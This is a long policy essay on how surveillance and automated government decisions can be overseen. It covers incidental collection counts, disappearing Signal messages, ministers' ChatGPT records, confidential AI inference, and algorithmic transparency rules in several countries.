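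Counts of targets can mislead in a similar way. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants. The count of targets, hundreds of thousands a year, leaves out the Americans whose messages are collected because they wrote to a target. Members of Congress began asking in 2011 how many Americans this affects. In 2017 the director of national intelligence said an estimate was infeasible because analysts would have to investigate people by hand to find out who was American, which would intrude further on their privacy.

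Kulshrestha and Mayer (2022), in *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, proposed a way to estimate how many Americans have their messages collected in foreign surveillance. The agencies know which addresses appear in the messages they collected, and email companies know which addresses people use from inside the United States. Secure multi-party computation can count the addresses on both lists without either side showing its list. Their protocol builds on the one Apple designed for its photo scanner. The result would be an estimate, since one person may have several addresses and some Americans live abroad, but it would be far better than no figure.

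An agency that uses AI to select suspects should publish similar counts: how many people's records the model processed, how many it flagged, how many of those an officer examined, and how many flags proved justified. It should also post a commitment to the model and its instructions before each search. Otherwise it could run hundreds of searches and register only the one that produced a convenient suspect.

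The judge needs these figures too. In the earlier example of a filter that flagged 99 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, a flagged person had about a 1% chance of being a plotter. A judge who hears that "a highly accurate system" flagged someone might assume the chance is closer to 99%. A proof that the agency's request matched her order would not correct that mistake.

The model can stay secret from suspects, just as a fraud model can stay secret from fraudsters, if a court or inspector with the necessary clearance reads it. The public should still get the counts and the rules about whose records the software may search.

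### What limits surveillance in practice

No court or agency is publicly known to use any of these oversight schemes. In August 2018, MIT News reported (*Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*) that the team behind the court ledger was exploring a real-world prototype with individual federal judges. Smith hoped court administrators would adopt it.

The closest working system to a surveillance log is Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates. Hicks explains that a browser can report a certificate that isn't in the log. Surveillance logs would need a similar check, such as a law requiring companies to refuse any order that isn't logged. Agencies have little reason to ask for that law. A log would be useful even without the more elaborate proofs. Hicks suggests it could let Britain's surveillance inspectors check far more police requests than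 they can by visiting offices.

Some limits in 2026 came instead from companies that make AI models. Anthropic's contract with the US Defense Department barred using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in February Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures.

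The department's position has some force, because voters elect a government, not a software supplier, to decide how to defend the country. Officials also said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. Anthropic answered that the law had not kept up, because agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone. If that is right, "any lawful purpose" includes much of what people mean by mass surveillance.

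OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department during the dispute. After criticism, it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The clause is useful, but a company can renegotiate it, and the government can switch suppliers or run a model whose weights anyone can download. On a classified network, only people with clearance can see whether officials obey the clause. An AI supplier with a large government contract also has even more reason to keep quiet than the email companies Smith complained about.

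## What happens when officials' messages and AI conversations are private by design?

Investigations into how officials used their powers depend on the records those officials left. The Robodebt inquiry, for example, obtained nearly a million documents. But many officials now discuss their work in apps that can delete messages after a few days, and some ask chatbots questions they would once have asked an adviser. Either habit can leave no record for an inquiry to examine.

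### Messages without a third copy

Archives work best when somebody other than the author keeps a copy. If two officials email each other through a government server, an archivist can retrieve the messages from it even after both officials delete their copies.

Signal, a free messaging app, removes that third copy. It encrypts messages end to end, and its server passes on the scrambled text without keeping it after delivery. The phones also change keys constantly and erase the old ones, so someone who recorded the scrambled text couldn't decrypt it later, even by seizing both phones. The only readable copies are on the phones, and users can set a timer that deletes those too. Together, the encryption and the timer can leave an archivist with no readable copy to request, either from a server or from the phones.

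In March 2025 senior members of the Trump administration used a Signal group to coordinate air strikes in Yemen. The national security adviser, Mike Waltz, had added the editor of *The Atlantic* by mistake, and the magazine published the messages. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the magazine's images showed the messages were set to disappear in one week. American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued under the Federal Records Act, which requires agencies to document their decisions and keep the records. Two days later, with both sides' agreement, Judge James Boasberg ordered the officials to make their best efforts to preserve their Signal messages from 11 to 15 March, though by then the Treasury had found only part of the chat.

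In June 2025, Judge Boasberg issued his main ruling in *American Oversight v. Hegseth* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He declined to order new record-keeping rules because all five agencies involved already told staff to copy official messages from outside apps to a government account within 20 days. He noted that this instruction covered messages about an office party as much as those about an air strike. But a message set to delete after one week can disappear 13 days before that deadline.

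He also found that he could do nothing about messages the officials had already deleted. American Oversight had asked for those messages to be recovered, but the request failed because the group had itself argued, to show that the case was urgent, that nobody can recover a deleted Signal message.

For chats that still existed, Boasberg ordered the agency heads to tell the acting Archivist of the United States about any federal records at risk of deletion. The Archivist then had to inform Congress and ask the Attorney General to act. The acting Archivist was Marco Rubio, who was also Secretary of State and a member of the Yemen chat. The Attorney General could still refuse, and Boasberg held that the Act gave him no power to order the officials to preserve the messages. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *American Oversight v. Hegseth*, the two sides said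 in September 2025 that they might resolve the case without the court. The summary lists no final outcome.

A European court demanded more of the European Commission. In 2022 Matina Stevi, a *New York Times* journalist, asked the Commission for text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Pfizer's chief executive, sent while the Commission was buying Covid-19 vaccines. The Commission replied that it held no such messages. EU courts normally presume such a statement is true, but an applicant can rebut the presumption with relevant and consistent evidence. As evidence, Stevi had an interview in which the chief executive said he and von der Leyen had exchanged texts.

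In *Stevi and NYT v. European Commission* (2025), the EU General Court held that this evidence was enough, and that the Commission therefore had to explain plausibly why it could not find the messages. The Commission could not say whether anyone had searched the president's phone or deleted the texts, and it only assumed that she had since changed phones. It argued that its rules required it to register only important, lasting information. The court replied that an institution can't make the right of access meaningless by failing to register its documents, and that the Commission hadn't explained why it thought these texts unimportant. The court annulled the refusal but did not order the Commission to release anything.

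The European approach is better suited to disappearing messages, because a court can demand an explanation even when the text no longer exists. The American judge could act only while there were still messages to save. But both cases depended on luck, since one official added a journalist to a chat by mistake and a company's chief executive talked freely in an interview. If everyone involved had been careful, the Commission's denial would probably have stood, and American Oversight might never have heard of the Yemen group.

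### A minister's questions to ChatGPT

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. In January 2025 *New Scientist* asked for his full ChatGPT history under freedom-of-information law. His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), refused in February, as its *FOI2025-00038* (2025) records. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* explains that the history included personal exchanges, so *New Scientist* asked again for official ones only.

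DSIT's *Response* (2025), published that March, contains Kyle's questions and ChatGPT's answers. He had asked which podcasts he should appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and what "digital inclusion" meant, and had requested simple explanations of antimatter and "quantum". The question about small businesses comes closest to policy. ChatGPT answered it with ten reasons and several possible remedies, including government grants. A historian could compare that list with what his department later did.

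One expert told *New Scientist* that the release could set a precedent, but DSIT soon refused similar requests. Three days after the release, somebody asked for the AI conversations of four other ministers in the department. DSIT confirmed in its *Response* (2025) that it held the information but refused the request as vexatious, because finding and removing the exempt parts would place a "grossly oppressive burden" on officials. In May the department also refused a request covering government ministers in general (*FOI2025-00262*, 2025).

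The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has since told public bodies in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that the law covers what staff generate with AI for work, along with their prompts. If the tool keeps past conversations, the body must search it when a request covers them. Officials can't withhold a chatbot's answer just because it is inaccurate. The ICO also advises public bodies to move official material from the chatbot into their own records systems.

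AI may also make the burden argument more common. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) reports that people are using AI to write more requests, and more complicated ones.

In August 2026, the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) sent agencies a memo that starts from the principle that using AI "does not, in and of itself, result in the creation of federal records", according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Whether it does depends on the circumstances. FedScoop reports that agencies must keep prompts that staff circulate to colleagues or use for official purposes, but needn't keep material for "personal convenience", such as unused query results. Under NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence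 Materials*, agencies may dispose of AI records only on a schedule that NARA has approved.

Deciding what counts as unused could be difficult. Suppose an official asks a chatbot for four policy options and adopts one. She could call the other three unused results, but they may interest a court more than the one she chose because they show what she knew about the alternatives.

A second difficulty is that some AI tools save nothing. According to Qflow's *NARA says AI use doesn't automatically create federal records*, a software vendor's summary, a prompt becomes a record only when someone has captured it in an agency system and then circulated it or used it officially. If that summary is right, an official can avoid creating a record by choosing a chatbot that doesn't store conversations. The ICO's advice leaves a similar gap, because the duty to search a tool applies only if the tool stores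 conversations.

King County, in Washington State, uses a simpler test. Prompts and results are public records if they relate to county business, and their content and function determine how long staff must keep them. Under this test, an official who lets an important conversation vanish has at least clearly broken a rule. No court or tribunal appears to have decided whether officials must preserve conversations with a chatbot that stores nothing.

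### How a provider can run a chatbot it can't read

DSIT could release Kyle's conversations because his ChatGPT account had stored them. AI companies can now build services that store nothing and that even their own engineers can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for this, which it calls confidential inference. The model runs inside a secure enclave, the same kind of hardware that can hide a model from its auditors. A typical conversation would work like this:

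1. When the enclave starts, it generates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the enclave.
2. The hardware signs an attestation, which includes the enclave's public key.
3. The user's device checks the attestation. If the enclave is running unfamiliar software, the device sends nothing.
4. The device encrypts the prompt with the enclave's public key. The provider's other machines pass the prompt along but can't read it.
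5. The enclave decrypts the prompt and runs the model, usually on a graphics chip with similar protections. It then encrypts the answer for the user's device.
6. The enclave erases the prompt and the answer, and the provider keeps no readable copy.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it optional to let users check that the software doesn't save or log what it decrypts. A service without that feature may still be confidential, but users have to take the model owner's word for it.

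Since 2024, Apple has run a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. An iPhone will send data only to servers whose software appears in a public, tamper-evident log, and Apple publishes that software so outside researchers can look for flaws. Apple says its staff cannot look inside a running server, and that the server deletes each request after answering it.

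Apple therefore publishes an unusual amount about the software behind its service, but the service keeps no record of conversations. This protects a citizen who asks about an illness or an asylum claim, because a hacker or a police force that later searches the server will find nothing. If an official uses the same service, anyone who inspects the published software can only confirm that there is no conversation to request.

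Suppose a manager at the benefits agency asks a confidential chatbot where to set the threshold for flagging claims. It warns her that 0.7 would catch more fraud than 0.8 but would wrongly flag many more people in one immigrant neighbourhood. She chooses 0.7 and writes in her memo only that the new threshold will save money. A court can later read the memo and test the flagging model, but it can't learn that she knew about the effect on the neighbourhood. If she had asked a human analyst instead, the analyst could have testified that she knew.

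The conversation might survive on her own device, since many apps keep a history there, but she could delete it as she could a Signal message. The agency's public commitment to the new threshold, of the kind Kroll and his co-authors propose, would be accurate but would not show how she chose it.

### Reasons to let officials talk in private

The usual argument for confidential deliberation is that it allows candour. Officials who expect to read their words in a newspaper may stop raising doubts, or stop writing them down. According to the Guardian, Tony Blair, whose government introduced Britain's freedom-of-information law, complained that it risked stopping the frank discussions that ministers and officials need. The argument applies especially well to chatbots, because people ask them things they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. The country benefits if a minister who doesn't understand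 quantum physics asks a person or a chatbot to explain it.

Some of the best evidence on candour comes from the US Federal Reserve. Until 1993 most members of its interest-rate committee didn't know that the Fed kept full transcripts of their meetings. After the transcripts became public knowledge, the Fed agreed to publish them with a delay of about five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) also found more conformity, but found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly. The results suggest that this benefit was the larger effect. So publicity discourages dissent, even when delayed by five years, but it doesn't clearly make deliberation worse overall.

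Security is another reason for privacy, because a company that stores a defence minister's prompts in readable form is an obvious target for foreign spies. The Yemen chat included the timing of attacks and the location of a target, so officials had good reason to encrypt it, although they should have used a government system.

Confidentiality also protects the people officials discuss. A caseworker may paste a claimant's medical history into a chatbot, or ask it how to handle a whistleblower's complaint. Neither the claimant nor the whistleblower agreed to become part of a public record. The EU General Court recognised this problem when it made the duty to keep documents subject to data-protection law.

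The need for candour is a better reason to delay publishing records than to destroy them, since officials have long written frank advice on the understanding that nobody outside government would read it for decades. Security and personal privacy are harder to reconcile with keeping records, because a thief can steal any copy that exists.

### Keeping a copy that nobody can read yet

A few weeks after the Yemen chat, a photographer caught Waltz using TeleMessage, a modified version of Signal that sends a copy of each message to an archive. The archive should have solved the records problem, but within days a hacker broke into the company's systems and obtained some customers' messages, because the archived copies were not end-to-end encrypted. The company suspended the service.

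In a better design, the phone would encrypt the archive copy before sending it, using a public key whose matching private key the archive keeps offline. Someone who broke into the server would then get only scrambled text. Whoever held the private key could still open everything early, so the design depends on choosing the right key holders.

Governments have long sealed archives and delayed their release, using laws and locked rooms instead of cryptography. British departments normally transfer records selected for preservation to the National Archives within 20 years, though people can request many of them sooner. Records released after 20 years are useful to historians but often come too late to hold officials accountable. Robodebt claimants could not have waited until 2035 to learn what officials knew in 2015. A sealed archive therefore also needs a way for a court or inquiry to open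 particular records early.

Opening sealed records early can also cause problems. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, who believed the tapes would stay sealed until their deaths. In 2011 the police asked for interviews that might help them investigate a 1972 murder, and American courts made the college hand some over. The police had a serious reason, but future interviewees will be less likely to believe a promise of confidentiality. Whoever runs an archive of officials' conversations should therefore tell them from the start who can open it and on what grounds.

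Cryptographers have tried to fix the opening date without relying on anyone's promise. In 1999 Ronald Rivest of MIT sealed a time capsule with a puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years to solve, because a computer must perform its calculations one after another. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years. A government that sealed informants' names this way might expose them 15 years early, and it could not open the file sooner for a court.

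A sealed archive also has to show that nobody has altered or removed its contents. It can put a hash of each encrypted message into a tree and publish the single code at the root every evening. Hicks explains that in the trees behind Certificate Transparency, the proof that a new version contains everything in the old one grows very slowly with the size of the log. For a million messages, the proof takes about 20 hashes. Outsiders could therefore check the archive every day without reading the messages. ARCHANGEL, a research project with the UK National Archives, tested a similar method on digital records. Officials' private messages do not appear to have such a log.

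A log can't show that a message is missing if nobody sent the message to it. Confidential inference offers a partial solution for AI conversations. An agency could run its chatbot in an enclave whose software encrypts each conversation for the archive and releases the answer only after the archive returns a signed receipt. Attestation would then show an auditor that the service keeps every conversation. iPhones use attestation to help check that Apple's service doesn't keep any. If a conversation later went missing, the receipt would prove that the archive had received it. These techniques already exist, but no government is publicly known to use them this way.

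The delay before publication would still matter in such a system. Hicks notes that people behave differently when they know someone is watching, which is why institutions rarely publish human deliberations in real time. If the manager at the benefits agency expected her questions to appear in a newspaper next month, she would probably ask a chatbot on her own phone instead.

No archive can capture what she does there, so the law has to make the unofficial route unattractive. The General Court's judgment suggests that once a claimant shows that a relevant conversation probably took place, the agency should have to explain why it has no copy. If it has no good explanation, the court could assume the worst, as Kroll and his co-authors suggest for a lost opening key.

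## What must governments disclose about their algorithms, and what may stay secret?

A claimant can't ask for the records of an automated system if she doesn't know the agency has one. After scandals like Robodebt, several governments began requiring agencies to reveal at least that such systems exist. Their rules differ in how much the public learns, what a person can find out about her own case, and which agencies may keep their systems secret.

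### The European register

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, which an annex lists by use. The list includes software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them, so the hypothetical agency's fraud model would probably count. A supplier can claim that a listed system isn't high-risk because it only does a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as a fraud model does.

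Under Article 49, the supplier must enter a high-risk system in an EU database before selling it, and a public authority must register its own use. Anyone can read the supplier's name, the system's purpose, and a short description of its data and logic. The authority's entry adds a summary of its impact assessment. A voter could learn from these entries that the fraud model exists and roughly what it does, but not how many honest people it flags.

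Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a closed part of the database, which only the European Commission and designated national supervisors can read. Entries there leave out the description of data and logic and the summary of the impact assessment. Because benefits fraud is often a crime, an agency with its own criminal investigators might argue that its fraud model belongs in the closed part.

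Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes fall outside the Act, whether a government or a contractor runs them. If a security service's model also helps the police with ordinary smuggling cases, the Act covers that use. But an excluded system has no entry even in the closed part, so supervisors may never know to check whether the exclusion applies.

Article 27 requires public bodies and some private ones to carry out an impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, whom the system may harm, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. The body writes the assessment itself and sends the results to a supervisor, but doesn't need the supervisor's approval.

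Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system seriously affects her. The agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if an official made the final decision, but other EU or national laws can restrict it.

Most of these rules do not apply yet. An amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the new dates.

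| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as benefits, policing and migration, including impact assessments (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI in certain large EU databases, such as those for visas and borders |

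*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the delay covers only sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Articles 49 (registration) and 86 (explanation) are outside those sections, so on paper they have applied since August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. A claimant who demanded an explanation today would probably face an argument about whether the right exists yet.

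The treatment of older systems matters more, because it gives an agency that does not want to publish anything a good reason to buy early. If the benefits agency installs its fraud model in November 2027, it has until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design. If it waits until January 2028, it must comply from the start.

The Omnibus also shortened some register entries. The Commission had proposed ending registration for systems that suppliers declare not to be high-risk. Legislators kept the requirement, and the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they removed the supplier's summary of its grounds from the entry, so the public will be able to see which exemption a supplier claims but not why it thinks the exemption applies.

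### A credit score in Vienna

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives Europeans a right to an explanation, and it binds public bodies as well as companies. The leading case on what this right requires is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025.

A woman called CK in court papers wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasons, the agency told her it had given equal weight to certain facts about her, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The agency gave no further explanation, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

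CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to determine what she should receive. His list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

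The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. The system's owner must explain it even if it is complex. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

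The benefits agency might, for example, tell a claimant that the model would not have flagged her if she had declared a rent of £650 instead of £900. She can then check whether £900 is right and argue that rent shouldn't count. This explanation also reveals far less than the expert's list. Suppose the model adds up 20 weighted facts and a constant. Anyone with the exact inputs and scores of 21 sufficiently different claimants could solve 21 equations to recover the whole formula, even if the agency had never published it.

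Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The Court held that a country can't settle the matter in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests in each case. The regulator or court then decides whether the company must disclose all, some or none of the protected details, but the person should still be told something. The same procedure applies when an explanation would expose other people's data.

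This is a sensible way to deal with the secrecy of a contractor's model, because the company has to show the secret to somebody before it can rely on secrecy. However, the Vienna court had also asked what rights a person should have when the evidence goes into a "black box" that only the judge can open, and the Court of Justice did not spell them out. CK may therefore have to argue about a formula she can't see before a judge who may not understand it. The EU's directive on trade secrets has a better rule for lawsuits over stolen secrets: at least one person from each side, and that side's lawyers, must have access.

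The GDPR right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, although the Court held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The fraud model probably falls within the rule if a caseworker approves almost every flag, but if she reviews each file properly, the claimant may have to wait until Article 86 applies.

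### Lists in Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, published in 2021, is a template in which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool, its purpose and its effect on decisions. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to *Government Departments*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Murray, 2026). Government policy, not an act of parliament, requires central departments and some of their associated bodies to use the standard, while councils and police forces can choose whether to take part.

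For years hardly any public bodies published records under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Parker counted nine in *AI in the public sector*, some time after the government had announced that the standard would become compulsory for departments. In 2024 the minister Peter Kyle admitted that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" (quoted from the Guardian in Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government*). There were 59 records by May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 in 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI website. The OECD post also reports that departments met a target to publish records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025, though the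 target did not cover their associated bodies.

Nobody outside government can tell whether the 125 tools listed are nearly all of the relevant ones or a small share. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets departments withhold information that could endanger people, hinder law enforcement, damage someone's commercial interests or help people game a system. The last two grounds could cover much of what is interesting about a contractor's fraud model. The government does not appear to publish how many tools it has left out on these grounds.

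Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, sets a federal department's duties according to the risk its system poses. Before using a system to make or support decisions about people, the department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system an impact level from I to IV, and publish the results. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. The department must also explain decisions to the people affected, in more detail at higher levels. When it buys proprietary software, it must keep the right to inspect and test the software and to let outsiders audit it. The fraud-model contractor could therefore keep its code secret from competitors, but would have to let an auditor see it.

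Canada also launched a wider AI register in November 2025, with more than 400 systems. Departments have published only a few dozen impact assessments, but this doesn't prove that they are evading the directive, because many of the systems summarise documents or do other work that involves no decisions about people.

In the United States, a 2022 law requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office sets out the current rules. Agencies must update their lists at least once a year and post a public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies can leave out sensitive uses. The memo sets stricter conditions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a serious effect on people's rights or safety. These conditions include testing, an impact assessment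 and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive them, but the agency must publish a summary of the waiver.

The US inventories released in December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies, about 14 times the British total. The totals are a poor measure of relative openness, because the US inventories include internal tools that a British department wouldn't have to record, and one entry may cover a system that affects ten people or ten million. Voters would learn more if each public total came with a count of withheld systems, which would rarely help a criminal.

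### What 23 Australian websites showed

Australia has tested disclosure from the reader's side. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 agencies that various laws authorise to automate decisions. Freedom-of-information law already obliges agencies to publish how they make decisions that affect the public, through what it calls the Information Publication Scheme. The results appeared in January 2026 as OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*:

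| What the agency's published information revealed | Agencies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That it used automated decisions | 4 | 17% |
| Some reference to them, without confirming use | 9 | 39% |
| No mention | 10 | 43% |
| A policy or guidelines on automated decisions | 0 | 0% |

Even the four agencies that disclosed their use of automation, including the tax office and the main benefits agency, did not make clear how it worked in practice.

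The reviewers read agency websites to test whether an ordinary person could find out about automation with a few simple searches. The method suits that question, but it is a poor way to measure how much automation agencies are hiding. The reviewers did not ask any agency what it used, and an agency with permission to automate may never have done so. They found outside evidence of automation at only one of the ten silent agencies. The report's text counts two agencies in all with undisclosed but likely use, while its appendix marks three. Keyword searches can also miss a tool that an agency describes in other words, and they can't show whether the four disclosures were complete.

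The 43% is therefore not the share of agencies that use automation secretly. It does show that when an agency's website doesn't mention automation, the public can't tell whether the agency automates thousands of decisions or none. OAIC recommends that every agency authorised to automate decisions state whether it does so, which would remove the ambiguity with little effort.

One of its examples concerns an agency that stated it did not use AI to make decisions without human oversight. That may have been true, but the agency's website didn't mention its software for calculating fees automatically. Like that software, most automated decision-making in the Australian government follows fairly simple rules. Robodebt's averaging did too, and the EU's AI Act would probably not have covered it, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The British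 and Canadian standards are broader and would have been more likely to cover it.

Unlike most of the other rules, Australian law also sets a consequence for failing to publish. An agency may not disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule if she could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had she known the rule. This would help a claimant who missed an unpublished deadline, but not one whom a fraud model flagged because of her age.

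The commissioner plans to state in official guidelines that agencies must publish their use of automation. Australia's Department of Education has replied that the changes should not add unnecessary administrative work. Mondaq reports that from 10 December 2026, agencies and companies must also disclose in their privacy policies when software makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect people.

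### Could a proof or a private audit replace disclosure?

None of these rules mentions zero-knowledge proofs or lets an agency offer one instead of a register entry or an explanation, but several provide for confidential inspection.

| Rule | What the public can read | Who can see more |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Purpose, basic logic, summary of the impact assessment; nothing for policing, migration and borders | Supervisors, who can demand documents, data and sometimes source code |
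| GDPR, after C-203/22 | Little about a particular system | The person affected; a court or regulator if the owner claims a secret |
| UK standard | A record for each tool, with exemptions | Nobody, under the standard itself |
| Canadian directive | Results of the impact assessment | Government and outside auditors; the person affected gets an explanation |
| US memo | A yearly inventory | The White House budget office |
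| Australian publication scheme | Information on how the agency makes decisions | Nobody, under the scheme itself |

Confidential inspection supplements public disclosure for ordinary systems but largely replaces it for European police and border systems, so the quality of inspection matters much more there. The AI Act lets supervisors examine a supplier's data through remote-access tools, so their powers could already cover an enclave audit. They can see source code only if other tests have proved insufficient. The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office appoint independent outside auditors for the systems it supervises, which are mainly those built on the supplier's own general-purpose model.

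The Omnibus comes closest to requiring PETs in a new article on bias. The article lets suppliers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect discrimination, provided that they use "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures" and do not pass the data to anyone else. A statistics office and a benefits agency that used secure multi-party computation to compare flag rates might meet the first condition. It is unclear whether sending randomly split data counts as passing it on, and regulators could usefully settle this.

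A cryptographic proof would have helped CK. The explanation she received didn't match how she was treated, and she couldn't show which of them reflected the formula. If the law had required Dun & Bradstreet to commit to its formula and prove that the score it sent her was the one it had given the phone company, that requirement would have exposed the mismatch without revealing the formula. The same method could support an explanation about rent by proving that the committed model would have cleared the claimant at £650.

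Legislators should therefore let an agency keep a model's weights and thresholds secret only if it provides a proof. Even then, the agency should have to disclose that the system exists, what law permits it, what kinds of data it uses and how often it is wrong. Those facts help fraudsters very little, and voters can't judge the system without them. Agencies might present a valid proof as full transparency, as Busuioc and colleagues fear suppliers will do with explanations. The law can reduce that risk by requiring an explanation as well as a proof and by letting a court read the rule behind the proof.

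The closed part of the EU database could use similar methods. The Commission could publish the number of entries for each country and purpose, along with a daily hash of the whole list. This would not show smugglers which model examines their lorries, but a later inquiry could use the hashes to check whether a police force had registered its system before using it or only after someone complained.

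## Who should decide what is opened, and who should hold the keys?

Disclosure laws leave much to the judgement of officials and judges. A department decides whether a tool is exempt, and a judge weighs a trade secret against a claimant's need to know. But if the agency has encrypted the file, whoever holds the key can override both decisions. Writers on privacy disagree about who should have that power, and each of five well-known positions suggests a different way to distribute the keys.

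### Cameras for everyone

The science-fiction writer David Brin would let almost everyone see surveillance footage. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, he imagines two cities with a camera on every lamp post. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any citizen can call up any camera, including those in police headquarters and in the room where officers watch the screens. Homes stay private, but an officer arresting a shoplifter knows that thousands of people may be watching.

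Brin thinks these two cities are the only choices. He argues that cameras and databases keep getting cheaper, and that officials, companies and criminals will use them whatever the law says, so a privacy law mainly stops ordinary people from watching back. He also argues that criticism is the only remedy for error anyone has found, and that leaders hate it.

In his 2008 reply, *Privacy and Power*, Schneier argued that mutual disclosure fails when one side is much stronger. A police officer who sees a driver's identity card can search databases for her name, open a record on her or add her to a watch list. She gains nothing comparable by seeing his card. Schneier therefore wants openness for governments and privacy for citizens. He cites the case of a teenager, arrested over a shooting in 2005, who secretly recorded his interrogation. A detective denied under oath that he had questioned the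 boy. After the recording came out, prosecutors offered the teenager seven years in prison instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

Brin argued in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that citizens can pool their power by joining campaign groups. He also asked who would decide which people count as a dangerous elite, since elites would probably write the definition and exploit its exceptions.

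Schneier is right that mutual transparency would not equalize power in a benefits agency. If the agency published every claimant's file and every caseworker's bank statement, claimants and caseworkers could see each other's records equally well, but only the caseworkers could stop the claimants' payments. Brin's question is still a good one, because disclosure rules need exemptions and officials usually write them.

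### Tools for the weak

Rogaway (2015) wrote *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* for his fellow cryptographers after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American and British agencies. He says that cryptography "rearranges power" because it determines who can do what with which information, so researchers who treat it as a set of neutral puzzles are engaged in politics without noticing. He wants them to ask whom their work helps and to build better defences against mass surveillance for the people being watched.

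Small design choices can decide who benefits. Identity-based encryption, for example, lets people use an email address as a public key, which is convenient. But a central authority computes everyone's private key, so it can read all their messages.

Rogaway gives some evidence that cryptographers have avoided political problems. He compared two papers from the early 1980s with roughly 4,000 citations each. One, by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, gave encryption a rigorous mathematical basis. The other, by David Chaum, showed how to hide who is writing to whom. Rogaway looked up where the ten most cited papers building on each had appeared, and found no conference or journal on both lists. Chaum's successors had mostly published outside the main cryptography conferences. Two papers are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that researchers at the core of the field gave little attention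 to a basic privacy problem.

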